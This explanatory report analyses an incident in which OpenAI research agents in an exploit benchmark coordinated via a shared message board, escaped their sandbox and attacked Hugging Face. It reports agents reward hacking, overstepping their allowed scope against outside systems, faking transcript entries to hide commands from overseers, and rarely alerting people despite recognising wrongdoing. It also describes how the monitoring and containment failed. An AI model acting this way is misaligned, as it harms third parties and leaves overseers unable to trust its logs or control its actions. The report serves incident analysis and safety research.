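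Of the three possible failures, a lack of power to intervene seems the least important. Monitoring was poor, but it raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff who decided not to stop the run were in effect predicting that agents passing notes to one another would do no serious harm. When OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July with the known route closed, it was in effect predicting that the agents wouldn't find another. They found one the next day. Both decisions failed because the predictions were wrong, and better monitoring alone might not have corrected them.

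According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article on the technical report, the company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. That conclusion is about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, while the failed forecasts bear on why nobody stopped them beforehand.

### What the agents were after

At first the agents' motive looked simple. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who had studied the attack and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

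Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. However, they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had got the flag and fail anyone who had cheated. According to the researchers, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could trick it.

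The agents were worried about a scorer that didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the flag was right, so they could have passed by submitting what they already had. Their false prediction about their overseer led them to do much more damage than simple cheating would have.

The evidence for this motive is the agents' written reasoning. The researchers used AI to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the AI had to pick each agent's main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two accounts may differ partly in emphasis, because an agent could look at earlier attempts both for answers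 and for clues about scoring.

These percentages are rough. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found it made errors and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose, though they saw no case of this.

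The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. Agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries of this kind. The ones the researchers found were small tests, apparently aimed at the imagined scorer and not at people. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed changed the logs its monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries the outside researchers found in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. If agents can alter the record, an overseer who relies on it has to predict when it will be accurate.

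### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

The general motive was foreseeable, because researchers have long known about *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, like the agent that collects points in a game instead of finishing it.

There were also grounds for expecting it in this test. The creators of ExploitGym estimate that the intended flaw can't be used in about 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. An agent that rarely gives up, has a large budget and faces an impossible task has little to do except look for another way to pass. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700:

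$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

OpenAI's training records contained another warning. When the company reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common as training went on. Training had rewarded some of these attempts, which reinforced them. Serious cases of unauthorised communication had also increased. A forecaster with these records might have predicted that the model would look for ways around its sandbox, but OpenAI did this analysis only after the attack.

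Predicting that the agents would act as a group was harder, because reward hacking alone is only a reason to expect each agent to try to raise its own score. Many agents helped others with no apparent benefit to themselves, and the researchers didn't notice any that tried to free-ride. To gather information for the rest, some even agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own task. One wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." The sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds, because many of these agents had concluded that the scorer would fail them anyway.

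Tests on single agents would have been a poor guide to this. Suppose, with invented figures, that one agent in a thousand would think of leaving a message for others. A tester who watched 100 agents working separately would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none do it, but among 20,000 agents, about 20 would be expected to. Each message can then draw in agents that would never have left one on their own. So even a tester who had measured the rate correctly in isolated agents couldn't have predicted how many would take part once they could communicate.

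Asking the agents about the rules wouldn't have helped much either. In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but carried on, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Across all the transcripts, the researchers found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

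The details startled people who study these risks professionally. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "an absolutely wild incident". One person's reaction doesn't show what a careful forecaster would have predicted. A fair summary might be that someone could have predicted the cheating, and perhaps attempts to leave the sandbox, but would have had much more trouble predicting a joint attack on Hugging Face, and no realistic chance of predicting its steps.

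### Whether better containment would have been enough

One reading of the incident is that OpenAI needed stronger barriers, closer monitoring and a rule for when to stop, not the ability to predict what the agents would do. If agents that are supposed to be isolated start exchanging messages, the isolation has failed, and staff can end the run without knowing what the agents will do next. Such a rule, applied on 27 June, would have stopped that run two weeks before the attack. Comparing incoming and outgoing orders would have helped Knight Capital in much the same way.

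OpenAI offers evidence for this reading. It claims that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, an automatic reviewer for OpenAI's coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. The product's instructions and surrounding software also reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task by more than 99 per cent.

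These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for. It has also said it used hindsight to make its retrospective reviews better at recognising the kinds of behaviour in this incident. If the current monitor benefited from that hindsight too, its success on this incident is weak evidence that it would catch the next one. A better test would be whether the monitor raises an alarm about harmful behaviour its designers haven't seen, similar to the harder test Chen and colleagues proposed for forecasts of misalignment.

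The second reading is that OpenAI had designed its containment for behaviour its staff had imagined, such as a model trying to connect to a forbidden address. They seem not to have planned for many agents using a software service to communicate with each other. The repairs of early July had the same weakness. OpenAI blocked the method agents had used to gain administrator access, but within days agents had found a new way to reach the internet and a new way to leave messages.

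Relying on barriers also means predicting how they will fail. Suppose an attack has to get past two barriers, each of which fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, both will fail about one time in a hundred. But if the same weakness defeats both, they may fail together one time in ten, in which case the second barrier adds nothing. At OpenAI, the shared service gave agents a way to communicate and to reach the internet, so one weakness undermined two restrictions.

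OpenAI's new plan takes this into account by calling for overlapping, independent controls and assuming that agents may take over any single machine or service. This improves on blocking known routes because it requires much less knowledge of what the agents will try. It still requires a coarse prediction that agents can't defeat all the barriers at once. OpenAI intends to have its own models continually attack the barriers to look for gaps, which should improve that prediction.

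The first reading seems right about what would have prevented this attack, since OpenAI could have stopped it without foreseeing any of its steps. The second explains better why OpenAI didn't stop it, because the people who saw the messages had no expectation that would have made the messages look dangerous. An automatic rule avoids this problem only if someone has thought to include the right warning sign. Agents also often leave files in shared places for innocent reasons, such as keeping notes for themselves, so a rule that ended every such run would interrupt a lot of ordinary research.

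### Pauses, safety cases and a shelved model

After 20 July, OpenAI stopped trusting its forecasts of the research model. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. One more version kept running without the company's knowledge until 29 July, when OpenAI found it and shut it down.

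OpenAI also delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs while it strengthened its safeguards. These pauses affected more than the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI may have judged that it couldn't yet predict with enough confidence what its next models would do during training, or whether its barriers would hold if the models behaved badly.

Under its new monitoring rules, OpenAI risks pausing harmless activity to avoid letting dangerous activity continue. Its goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of a sign of dangerous behaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, responders let a suspicious run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

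In September, OpenAI called for *safety cases* before large training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably under stated conditions, which makes it a coarse prediction that other people can check. Anyone writing a safety case for the July tests would have had to argue that the agents couldn't communicate or reach the internet, and a reviewer who knew what had happened in May could have rejected it. But a safety case can also omit a danger that neither its writers nor reviewers have thought of. For example, an argument that considered each agent separately might have looked convincing in April, before the first request on the message board.

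OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That was enough reason not to release it, even if OpenAI didn't know what the model would do outside that scope.
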